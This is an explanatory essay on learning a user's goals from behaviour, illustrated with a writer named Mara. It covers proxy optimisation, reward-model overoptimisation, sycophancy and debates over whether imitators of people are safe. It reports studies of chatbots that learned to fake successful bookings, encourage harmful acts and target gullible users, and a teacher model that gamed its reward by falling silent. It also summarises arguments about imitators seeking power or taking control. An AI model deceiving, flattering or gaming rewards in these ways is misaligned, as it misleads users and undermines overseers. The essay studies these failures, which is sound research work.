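An observer can also interfere with the results a user gets. Biechy and colleagues considered users with confirmation bias, who discount bad results more heavily the more they expect good ones. If the observer makes the user's favourite option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user soon abandons it and a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to separate the two types almost completely. A gentler version, which waited for users to choose the option themselves, took 27 rounds. The researchers consider even 16 failures far too disruptive for real people, and they say that systems should never fabricate results.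 The method also can't detect Mara's fixed habit of overlooking good sessions, because she sees every failure accurately and would react to forced failures as an unbiased person would.

### Learning the mistakes along with the goals

Several researchers have tried to infer a person's errors and goals together. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, who specified biases such as short-sighted planning and overweighting the present. They then used Bayesian inference to estimate which of these biases a person has and what the person wants. The more successful program in the Alice example works this way.

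This can work because the listed explanations predict different behaviour. If Mara simply preferred sleep, she would have little reason to set an early alarm, whereas if she overweights the present, she will set one the evening before and may leave her phone across the room. When those are the only two candidates, the alarm is strong evidence that she wants to get up. But the list may be missing the true explanation, which could be that she sets the alarm early because she enjoys dozing. The possibility that Mara acts against her aims is also missing, only because the researchers left it out.

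Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan (2019) tried to learn the biases instead of listing them. Rohin Shah explained in an interview with Daniel Filan that a neural network served as the planner, and the program adjusted both the planner and the reward until together they reproduced the behaviour of simulated people. Without further assumptions, the method failed, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest. The learned planner and reward together predicted the behaviour, but pursuing the learned reward scored about zero on average, no better than pursuing a random reward.

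The team then tried two ways of adding information, both of which assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. In the first, the team gave the program information about what the person wanted in half of the tasks. The program learned the planner from those tasks, froze it, and used it to infer the rewards in the rest. In the second, the program started with a planner trained to act perfectly and changed it only as much as needed to match the person's behaviour. This second method assumes that people are nearly rational, which rules out the possibility that Mara always does the opposite of what she wants.

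For the first approach, Mara could tell her assistant on some days exactly what she was trying to do, such as catch the 9:05 train. The assistant could then learn how she tends to go wrong. This would work only if she makes the same mistakes with trains as with books. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that Shah's team itself reported significant practical difficulties in learning biases.

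Earlier work usually fitted one value of β, the consistency in the noisy-choice formula, to a whole scenario or type of feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) keeps the formula but varies β with the particular response a person is judging, so that judgements likely to reflect a bias count for less and the system doesn't have to discard everything from that scenario. For Mara, this might mean giving less weight to pressing snooze at seven than to setting the alarm at eleven the night before. Her preference for getting up could then outweigh her snoozing. But somebody has to decide that the evening choice deserves more trust, and they can't work that out from her behaviour.

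### Assumptions people share

People constantly infer one another's goals, and they often agree. A friend who saw Mara set an alarm every night and snooze it every morning would probably guess that she wanted to get up. The theorem applies to the friend as much as to a machine, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they fail. If researchers could write those assumptions down, or a system could learn them, inferring the rest from behaviour might be manageable.

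Language models appear to have learned about many human goals from human writing. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk about her work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, Dragan (2024) recalls an old worry that a robot told to clean a room would destroy an elaborate house of cards. Gemini, Google's language model, can now infer that the owner probably cares about the house of cards. Her concern is therefore now that a model may be able to infer what people want without its developers training it to pursue that. When she gave a model a moral question in 2024, its answer changed with the wording.

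This improves on the noisy-choice formula, which cannot recognise procrastination. LongNAP's statement that a user procrastinates heavily on writing relied on this kind of knowledge, because a log of screen activity records delay but not regret. However, the assumptions describe people in general. Most people who snooze for months may wish they didn't, but Mara could be recovering from an illness and need the sleep. A language model trained on text about thousands of procrastinators could mistake her for one of them and give an explanation that almost everyone except Mara would find reasonable.

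### Where simple error models work

In some tasks, a crude error model is good enough. Barnes and colleagues used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, in what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning. Recommendations based on the result improved route quality by 16% to 24%. In an earlier study of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, the model correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes it was tested on.

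Goals are unusually easy to infer in these tasks. Nearly everyone who starts a trip wants to reach the destination, the options are on the map, and a bad choice wastes a few minutes. Observers can also sometimes assume the goal and infer something else. Anderson and colleagues, whom Rawat and Rust also cite, assumed that professional tennis players want to win, and used their serves to infer what the players believed about their chances.

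Christiano accepts that simple error models work for such narrow tasks, but he doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company, where the consequences spread too widely. Skalse and Abate likewise think researchers might eliminate both ambiguity and errors in the model of the person only in very narrow domains. Mara's assistant could probably learn from her past trips which route to her editor's office she prefers. Whether she should spend tomorrow morning on messages or on the book depends on her health, her deadline, her friendship with her editor and how much the book still matters to her, even though it seems a smaller decision than designing a city.

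## What happens when a system optimises a proxy for what the user wants?

Mara's behaviour doesn't settle what she wants, so a developer may skip the question and reward the assistant for something it can count. To see what that might cost her, suppose we know how much each working day is worth to her, which no real developer does. A day with m hours of messages and w hours of writing is worth

U = √m + √w.

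The square roots mean that each extra hour of either activity adds less than the hour before.

| | Messages | Writing | Value to Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of her habit | 6 hours | 2 hours | 3.86 |
| Best split | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4.00 |
| Optimiser rewarded only for messages | 8 hours | 0 hours | 2.83 |

The copy's day falls short of the best day by 0.14, and the optimiser's day falls short by 1.17, more than eight times as much. Copying repeats Mara's error at its original size, but the optimiser enlarges it because moving another hour from writing to messages always raises its score. The first such hour leaves Mara worse off by 0.22, and the second by a further 0.82.

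Rewarding the assistant for hours of writing would work better at first. Moving two hours from messages to writing gives Mara the best split, but a system that kept going would end at eight hours of writing and no messages, which is again worth 2.83. With this formula, any day with some of both activities is worth more than a day with only one, so the copy beats either optimiser unless Mara already spends no time on one of them. If she cared only about writing, hours of writing would be a perfect measure of what she wants, and the writing optimiser would beat the copy.

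### What the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and the proxy counts only some of them. The person's utility and the proxy are both continuous, and each rises with every attribute it depends on. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can grow only if another shrinks. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

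Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there. If one were any higher, the system could score better by shifting a little from it to something the proxy counts, as happens with Mara's writing.

The second theorem gives a condition under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. For every level of utility u, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or worth less than u. If this holds, then for any u, however low, fully optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings the person's utility down to u or below, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary for this guarantee.

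Mara's hours can't fall below zero, so her loss in the example is limited. Her health or her friendship with her editor could deteriorate much further, and a count of messages measures neither. The theorem assumes that the system increases the proxy as far as possible, so it doesn't show that a little optimisation does harm.

A proxy can also mislead by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for a step towards a goal can stop a system from ever reaching the goal. Suppose a system earns 1,000 points when Mara finishes a book, which takes 1,000 days, and two points for each day she spends tidying the outline. The developer may have added the second reward only because an outline helps to finish a book. But finishing the book earns an average of one point a day, so a system that maximises its average score will have Mara tidy her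 outline forever.

### Overoptimising a learned score

Developers of language models usually optimise a learned score instead of a simple count. They collect people's choices between pairs of responses and train a reward model to predict those choices. They then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model, which is a proxy for those people's judgement.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimised too far against a proxy. Asking people to judge at every stage would have been expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised language models to score well on the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the score from the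 large model rose at first and then fell.

To measure the amount of optimisation, they used KL divergence, which compares a new policy π with the starting policy π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log [π(a)/π₀(a)].

If the starting policy takes an action half the time and the new one always takes it, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). Writing n drafts and keeping the highest-scoring one gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 2 nats for 20 drafts and 10 nats for 60,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the true score for this method followed

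R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Noise alone can't explain the fall in true quality. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A draft that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point above average in true quality, so choosing higher scores still helps. For true quality to fall, selecting for high scores must also select for something that makes responses worse, just as a high message count takes hours away from Mara's book.

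Over-optimisation can happen even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that, like DITTO, train directly on comparisons. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not remove it and may have made it worse.

A recent result covers how much data safe optimisation requires. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the average gain in true quality is at most

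σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is how much response quality varies, K is the divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit and risks exploiting errors in the proxy. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best true score grew with √(log M), as the theory predicts. The judge was again a large reward model, so nobody has yet confirmed the pattern with human preferences.

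If Mara supplies 50 comparisons and all of them are relevant (p = 1), the logarithm is 4.6 and the limit is about 3.0σ. With 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 12 to 14 nats and the limit is only 5.2σ. These are only upper limits, so the small difference between them is weak encouragement for someone with little data. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. At ten ratings a day, Mara would need more than six months to supply that many, so her assistant would have to rely heavily on other people's preferences.

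### Engagement as a proxy

Online platforms rarely know what a visit was worth to a user, but they can count clicks and minutes. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and only the reflective self's benefit counts. The user sees one item after another. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gains v on average from each item until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each item. Every item also costs W, the value of what the user could have done instead. The averages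 are

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each formula, the first term covers the items the reflective self wants, and the second covers the items the user consumes after those. If the net benefit would be negative, the user does not use the system at all. The researchers call p "moreishness".

Suppose that for Mara's messages v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.75:

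| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

If a platform changes only moreishness, sessions are longest at the level of moreishness where the user gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens in their model, even if the platform's only aim is to make users happy. The platform can't detect the problem from session length. If better content raised q to 0.8 with no moreishness, Mara would also look at five items, but her net benefit would be 5 instead of 3.

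Moreish content may also be more valuable, in which case engagement and benefit can rise together for a while. The model assumes that the reflective self foresees the wasted time and can leave for good. But Mara needs her messages to reach her editor, so she might keep using them even if they left her worse off.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement with what users say they want in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

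Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Participants liked the algorithm's choices slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Engagement was therefore a weak proxy for what users said they wanted overall, and a misleading one for political tweets.

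The researchers also re-ranked the same tweets by participants' stated preferences. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mainly by removing tweets from participants' political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about as common. Each person's ranking drew on only about 20 tweets, half of them selected for engagement, so a platform with more tweets to choose from might get a better result. The study covered a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

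### Approval as a proxy

An assistant can optimise users' ratings instead of the time they spend using it, but people sometimes approve of responses that are bad for them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users tempted by drugs, theft or violence gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them, so it learned to do that. The chatbot learned these behaviours within a few rounds of training, even though the starting model already had safety training.

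The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The targeted users' profiles described them as gullible, which made them easy to identify, but the model also targeted such users when their profiles did not mention gullibility.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, although it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped inventing bookings but turned to a subtler deception, discouraging people from travelling by, for example, asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in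 such weather.

These experiments show that training can exploit a weakness in users' ratings, but they don't show how many real users have one, because the simulated users were designed to reward harmful responses. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for a model trained on one person. A model usually has no information about individual paid raters, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many of them share. If Mara gives a thumbs-up whenever her assistant tells her that the messages can't wait, no other users' ratings will correct a model trained only on hers.

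OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related failure in a real product. An update to GPT-4o, completed on 25 April 2025, made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

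OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the launch, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it because of the positive user results. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April. Measuring approval in the trial couldn't have revealed the problem, because the training had partly optimised for approval.

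The trial users' reaction fits what Cheng and colleagues found, that people trust and prefer flattering models. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on the research, reports that chatbots sided with the poster in 51% of about 2,000 Reddit posts where most commenters thought the poster was in the wrong. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people more certain that they were right. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%.

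### What memory adds

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the failed update, that one default personality couldn't suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. An assistant that remembers its users could suit each of them better, but it also knows more about what each would like to hear. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

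Later studies found stronger signs that context about a user can make models more sycophantic. Calacci and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave models two weeks of real conversations from each of 38 users. Summaries of what a model remembered about a user produced the largest increases in excessive agreement, including 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the effect doesn't depend on knowing the user, since Llama 4 Scout's agreement rose by 15% even with invented conversations that had nothing to do with the person. Context made models reflect a user's viewpoint more, but only when they could work out what it was.

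*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models that use a memory system with models that directly read earlier chats in which a user had expressed a misconception. The memory systems led to more sycophancy, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from a conversation, possibly because a short note keeps what the user believes and drops the discussion that cast doubt on it.

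This matters for products such as Computer History, which turn activity into notes. Mara's log could produce a note that she "prefers to start with messages", which the assistant might later use to reassure her that the habit suits her. *PersistBench* (2026) classes an answer as memory-induced sycophancy if a stored belief or trait influences it when the question calls for a neutral answer. By that test, the assistant can use the note to arrange her screen, but the note shouldn't influence its answer when she asks whether her mornings are helping the book.

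*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou et al., 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without the user asking. About half contained psychological insights about the user. Since 84% of the memories were faithful to what the user had said, checking them for accuracy wouldn't remove the problem. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) proposes testing filters on what an agent may store and measuring how much useful personalisation remains.

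Knowing the user can make some kinds of sycophancy worse but not others. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalised models hedged more and gave more emotional validation. But when people described personal conflicts, the models were no more likely to accept their framing of events, and on open-ended questions they accepted the user's framing less often. An assistant could therefore sympathise with Mara about her morning and still tell her that she should have been writing.

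### Staying close to the imitator

If the harm comes from optimising a proxy too hard, a developer could limit how far the system moves from a copy of the user. The usual training penalty for KL divergence from the starting model does something similar.

The argument for this is that unusual actions add much more to the divergence than common ones. Suppose a copy of Mara would send an unfinished chapter to a reviewer once in a million opportunities. A system that always sent it would have a divergence of log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. If the copy opens messages first on 60% of mornings, a system that does so every morning adds only 0.5 nats a morning. If the copy would never take an action, any chance that the system takes it makes the divergence infinite.

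A limit would also help with Mara's working day. Suppose the copy chooses messages with probability 0.75 each hour, which gives six hours on average. A system then collects as much reward as it can within a daily limit on divergence. The table gives the value to Mara of the resulting average split:

| Daily limit (nats) | Rewarded for messages | Rewarded for writing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure copy) | 3.86 | 3.86 |
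| 0.5 | 3.61 | 3.98 |
| 1.15 | 3.39 | 4.00 |
| 2.4 | 2.83 | 3.97 |
| None | 2.83 | 2.83 |

A tight limit reduces the damage from a bad proxy, and with a better proxy the system can improve on the copy. The best limit is zero for the bad proxy and 1.15 for the better one, but a developer can't tell which limit to use without knowing something about what Mara values. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty brought no measurable improvement in the true score at a given distance from the starting model. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although they warn that this may depend on their settings.

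*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) raises a deeper objection. The penalty measures distance from a model of the person, and that model may give some probability to things the person would never do. Mara would never send out an unfinished chapter, but a model trained on only a few examples of her finishing chapters may still give that action some probability. If the probability is 1%, a system that always sends out unfinished chapters receives a penalty of only 4.6 nats, although the penalty would be infinite if it were measured against Mara's actual behaviour.

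Their main theorem shows that this can happen even with an ideal imitator, which considers every computer program that could have produced the person's record and gives more weight to shorter ones. For any program that predicts Mara well, there is a slightly longer one that does the same until something happens for the first time, such as an email from a film producer, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. Both programs fit the record equally well until that email arrives, so the imitator has to give the second one some weight, and how much depends on how much longer it is.

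When the email arrives, a system can switch to pursuing nearly the maximum reward while adding a limited, one-off amount of divergence. The limit depends on how simple the reward and the new event are, not directly on the amount of training data. More data helps only by using up the simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

It is therefore important to limit the total divergence, not just the average. An average limit of 1.15 nats a day adds up to about 420 nats over a year. If the system could carry over what it didn't use, it would have more than enough for an action that the copy would take once in a million opportunities.

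Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model released in 2023. One copy played a student, and another system, trained with reinforcement learning, played a teacher that received more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers limited the teacher's divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned the teacher half the maximum reward each time. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which staying silent added almost none. When GPT-3.5 compared conversations, it rated the original model's teaching above this teacher's in 89% of cases.

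A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to something the model would do about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that real teachers fall silent even that often, so the system probably diverged further from human behaviour than from the model of it. A silent teacher is not a catastrophe, the experiment did not test the claim that the most rewarding policies tend to be simple, and the theorem concerns an imitator that no computer could run. But the system did use up its allowed divergence early to switch to a simple behaviour that people would rarely choose.

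The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Where the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the person for help with the remaining probability. If the set includes the true model, a system that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the person, and any action the person would never take is ruled out. Requests for help become rare over time.

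Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of this method. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic. The method would also do little about Mara's habits. Every plausible model of her would open messages first on more than half of mornings, so a system could do it every morning while diverging from those models by about half a nat each time.

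## Is a faithful copy of a person a safe agent?

Limits on divergence keep an agent close to a copy of the user, on the assumption that this is safe. Some researchers go further and propose using the copy itself as the agent. They argue that if it acts as Mara would, it will pursue her goals without anyone having to write them down or pick a number to stand in for them. Others worry that even a slightly inaccurate copy could be dangerous.

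### A model that asks its user

Gwern Branwen's *Guardian Angels* (2026) proposes a language model that emulates one user's personality, values and preferences instead of acting as a general-purpose assistant. In Branwen's view, ordinary chatbots don't learn permanently from corrections, so an hour spent correcting one is largely wasted. They also tend to act on whatever text they receive, including instructions in a hostile email.

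Branwen would start with a model trained on varied text and train it further on everything available about the user, such as emails, chat logs and notes. The training would then continue as new text arrives, a technique known as dynamic evaluation. Each update would include a little older data, so that new material doesn't overwrite old skills. Several separately trained versions would run side by side, and differences between their predictions would mark the cases where it is uncertain what the user would do. She would answer questions about those cases, and the system would train on her answers. She should get frequent questions at first and later only a few hard ones a day. Continual training makes such a system at least three times as expensive to run as a frozen model of the same size, and Branwen suggests planning for more than $1,000 a month.

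Suppose a stranger emails Mara's assistant and tells it to forward her manuscript. An ordinary chatbot may treat the email as an instruction. Branwen speculates that a model trained to act as Mara would resist the attack, because it would treat the email as she would, as an odd request from someone she has never met.

Branwen writes that the model would be trustworthy because it is "by definition, allied with its principal", meaning its user, and shares her values and goals. But this defines a guardian angel without showing that training on Mara's emails would produce one. Branwen thinks it can, partly because the main differences between people's personalities and morals might take only a few kilobits to describe, so well-chosen questions would reveal them quickly. The evidence so far is less encouraging. Survey twins captured little of what was particular to each person, although they were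 frozen models reading a transcript, the approach Branwen rejects. LongNAP did train on one person at a time, but most of its forecasts were still substantially wrong.

Branwen has founded a company to build these models and began exploring a prototype in summer 2026, using about a gigabyte of personal writing that includes more than a million chat messages. Few users could supply that much text, and Mara couldn't. One test is whether the model can turn a one-sentence topic into an essay that Branwen would publish unchanged.

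Asking Mara questions helps, and Branwen's hopes for fast learning rest partly on guarantees like those for DAgger. But what Mara says she would do can differ from what she does, and the model would train on both. To share her values, it would have to identify which of the two expresses them.

Branwen accepts some drift in the copy's values if it is too slow to matter within a human lifetime, and the user can handle the cases that remain uncertain. Branwen expects this to allow more than 99% autonomy, but not the supervision of millions of AI systems over thousands of years of their own experience. Branwen doesn't claim to have solved AI alignment in general.

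### Copying values without separating them out

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (Wyeth, 2025) makes a more theoretical case for copying. If someone scanned Mara's brain and simulated it on a computer, the simulation would care about her book and her friends, and probably about Mara. It could also run faster than her brain does. Wyeth takes this as proof that a more capable agent can share a person's values, and suspects there may be no other way to get such an agent. Nobody can yet make such a scan, so Wyeth proposes approaching it gradually, by training a program on a person's behaviour and brain activity until it works as a simulation of that person would.

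Copying a person avoids the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann found in goal inference, because the copy reproduces the person's goals and planning together, so nobody has to separate them. If Mara wants to finish her book but plans badly, the copy will do the same. But nobody can remove the bad planning without first separating it from the goals.

The argument works only if the copy keeps acting as the person would in new circumstances and over long periods. Wyeth doubts that a large neural network imitating a person would do this by default, and sets several conditions.

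The hardest condition, in Wyeth's view, is that the training data must include everything outside the person that affects what the person does. If the data omits the editor's evening phone calls, a model can better predict what Mara does in the morning by predicting the editor, perhaps from publishing schedules and the state of the book trade. The more the model relies on predicting the editor, the less it is simply a model of Mara, and the argument covers only models of Mara. Meeting this condition would take a very carefully controlled environment, and Wyeth isn't sure how difficult that would be in practice.

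Wyeth would also give the model recordings of brain activity, which make a person's next action much easier to predict. But a recording from a moment earlier may show that Mara has already decided to open her messages, and the model could then predict the action without learning how she reached the decision. The recordings should therefore get older as training goes on, so that the model has to infer more and more of her thinking.

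The model should also be trained from scratch. Wyeth warns strongly against finetuning a huge existing model, because a model that begins with no knowledge probably won't start out much smarter than the person, even if the other precautions fall short. *Guardian Angels* does finetune an existing model. It has to for an ordinary user, because one person's emails are far too little text to teach a model English.

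Finally, people learn, so a copy of Mara frozen last Friday lacks whatever she has found out since. Wyeth wants the copy to learn as the person would. This requires a theory of learning, which Wyeth has been trying to develop, with little progress so far. A developer might supply the learning another way, such as by rewarding the copy for each finished chapter. The copy would then be partly a reward maximiser, and an argument about faithful copies would no longer apply to it.

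Even a perfect copy can misapply a person's wishes about herself. Mara wants to write the book herself. If a copy kept this wish unchanged, it would try to write the book itself, and might finish it before she could. Wyeth accepts that such wishes need translating between the person and the copy, and that this can fail for people whose values are mostly about themselves. An emulation might even scheme against its original if she made it work constantly for no reward.

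A commenter on the proposal raised the simpler problem that some people are cruel or amoral, and a faithful copy of one would be dangerous to everyone else. Wyeth replied that there should be copies of many people, so that the others could band together and enforce norms, as people do now. That is a reasonable answer for a society, but it implies that fidelity alone makes a copy only as safe as the person it imitates.

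### Planning slightly too far ahead

The danger that most worried David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, is a copy that is nearly right. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A flexible model that favours simple explanations, trained to imitate a person's decisions, should learn a good approximation of the process behind them, which includes planning.
2. It probably won't learn that process exactly.
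3. It might therefore plan towards something the person doesn't want. Such a planner would probably have instrumental goals, meaning aims that are useful for almost any purpose, such as getting money or influence, and could be dangerous.

Krueger's example is a person who plans over a limited period and a model that learns the same kind of planning without the limit. To see how small the difference can look, suppose a task costs Mara C minutes now and saves her r minutes on every later day. If she looks H days ahead, she does the task when

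rH > C.

Say H is 60. Mara will spend half an hour setting up an email filter that saves two minutes a day, because she recovers the time in 15 days. She ignores gadgets that save nothing. A planner with no limit would make the same two choices, and its description is shorter because it doesn't include the number 60. But it would also spend ten hours to save one minute a day, which takes 600 days to recover. It would accept any one-time loss for any permanent gain, however tiny. Since another such gain is usually available, it might never get round to the book. For a more capable system, the permanent gains would include money, access to other people's computers and influence over the editor.

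Krueger was quite uncertain how much this matters and listed some reservations. An approximate copy may be good enough, with relatively harmless mistakes. The person may also have information that the model lacks, in which case the model might predict their decisions in a very different way. And developers could choose a type of model that can't represent planning, although it would presumably copy Mara badly when she outlines a chapter.

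### How much the reply defeats

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, answer Krueger and rebut five other arguments that an advanced imitator would cause human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A system that took control and accepted extinction would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, which an advanced imitator should not be.

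They restate Krueger's argument in four steps, which go further than the original post:

1. "Achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would".
2. At some point, the simpler idea will be the best description of some of the human actions that the imitator has seen.
3. In similar situations, the imitator will then act in the best possible way instead of the human way.
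4. The best possible way usually involves taking control of humanity, so as to put every available resource into X.

Cohen and Hutter reject the second and third steps. Against the second, they point out that even very thorough human effort, such as agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, is easy to tell apart from taking over the world just to be sure. The argument works only if "competence" means ordinary good work when the model is learning and world domination when it acts. Against the third, they say that a predictor has to account for all its data, and that a model in which people always act like people is simpler than one that makes an exception for three special situations, where they plan perfectly.

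They also consider a variant, which they don't attribute to Krueger, in which a model might settle on the wrong explanation because it differs from the right one by only a small edit. They answer that training judges an explanation by how well it fits the data, so an advanced system will probably make a small edit that improves the fit.

This works only if something in the data fits the right explanation better. Suppose Mara once refused the ten-hour task. A model with a 60-day limit might have given that refusal a probability of 90%, and a model with no limit 1%. One such refusal favours the first model by 90 to 1, and three favour it by 729,000 to 1, more than enough to outweigh its slightly longer description. But if the record contains only the email filter and the useless gadgets, the two models fit equally well, and choosing the simpler one means choosing the wrong one.

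People often pass up chances to gain money and influence, so a long record of almost anyone would be strong evidence against modelling them as a planner without limits. The reply therefore seriously weakens the step from Krueger's premises to his conclusion, at least where the conclusion is a catastrophe. It does not defeat either premise. On the first, Cohen and Hutter themselves allow that an imitator may need to simulate ordinary human planning. On the second, Mara's record could rule out an unlimited horizon without showing whether she plans 60 or 90 days ahead, and it contains little evidence about situations she has never faced.

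The appeal to history also has a weakness. Nobody has ever been able to take control of humanity, so history doesn't show what people would do if they could. It is better evidence about an imitator with roughly human abilities than about a much more powerful one. The observation that hardly anyone would accept human extinction doesn't have this weakness.

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is about extinction. An imitator could fully meet their standard of safety and still open Mara's messages first on 60% of mornings, make her usual excuses to her editor and never finish the book.

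### Predicting a person and being one

Developers train an imitator to predict, and *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting someone can take more intelligence than being them. (GPTs are language models of the kind behind ChatGPT.) In one example, a text lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its primes. The writer can choose 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633, but a model that has to predict what follows 8,633 must factor it, which is harder, and far harder when the primes are very large. Similarly, a person may spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict as it goes along.

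A good predictor can also reproduce a person's mistakes without being as error-prone as that person. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows you well enough to guess which errors you will make, and performs them.

Mara sometimes mixes up dates. One copy might reproduce this because it mixes up dates in the same way. Another might work out the right date and predict that Mara will get it wrong. Their predictions could be identical, so testing them on recordings wouldn't tell them apart. But they might behave very differently once a developer trained them further or gave them a new task, because the second has abilities that Mara lacks.

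In the comments on the essay, Yudkowsky confirmed his point that the difficulty of the training task isn't limited to human level. Several commenters accepted this, but one objected that the argument doesn't fully support the title. Training a model on a prediction task doesn't establish what the trained model is. A task can also include parts that no model ever masters. Predicting everything Mara types would include predicting her randomly generated passwords, but a model can fail at every password and still predict the rest of her typing well. When her mistakes are systematic, the most efficient way to predict them may be to reproduce the thinking that leads to them. The commenter who objected to the title also thought the question had little practical importance by 2024, because developers were training models on synthetic text and human feedback as well.

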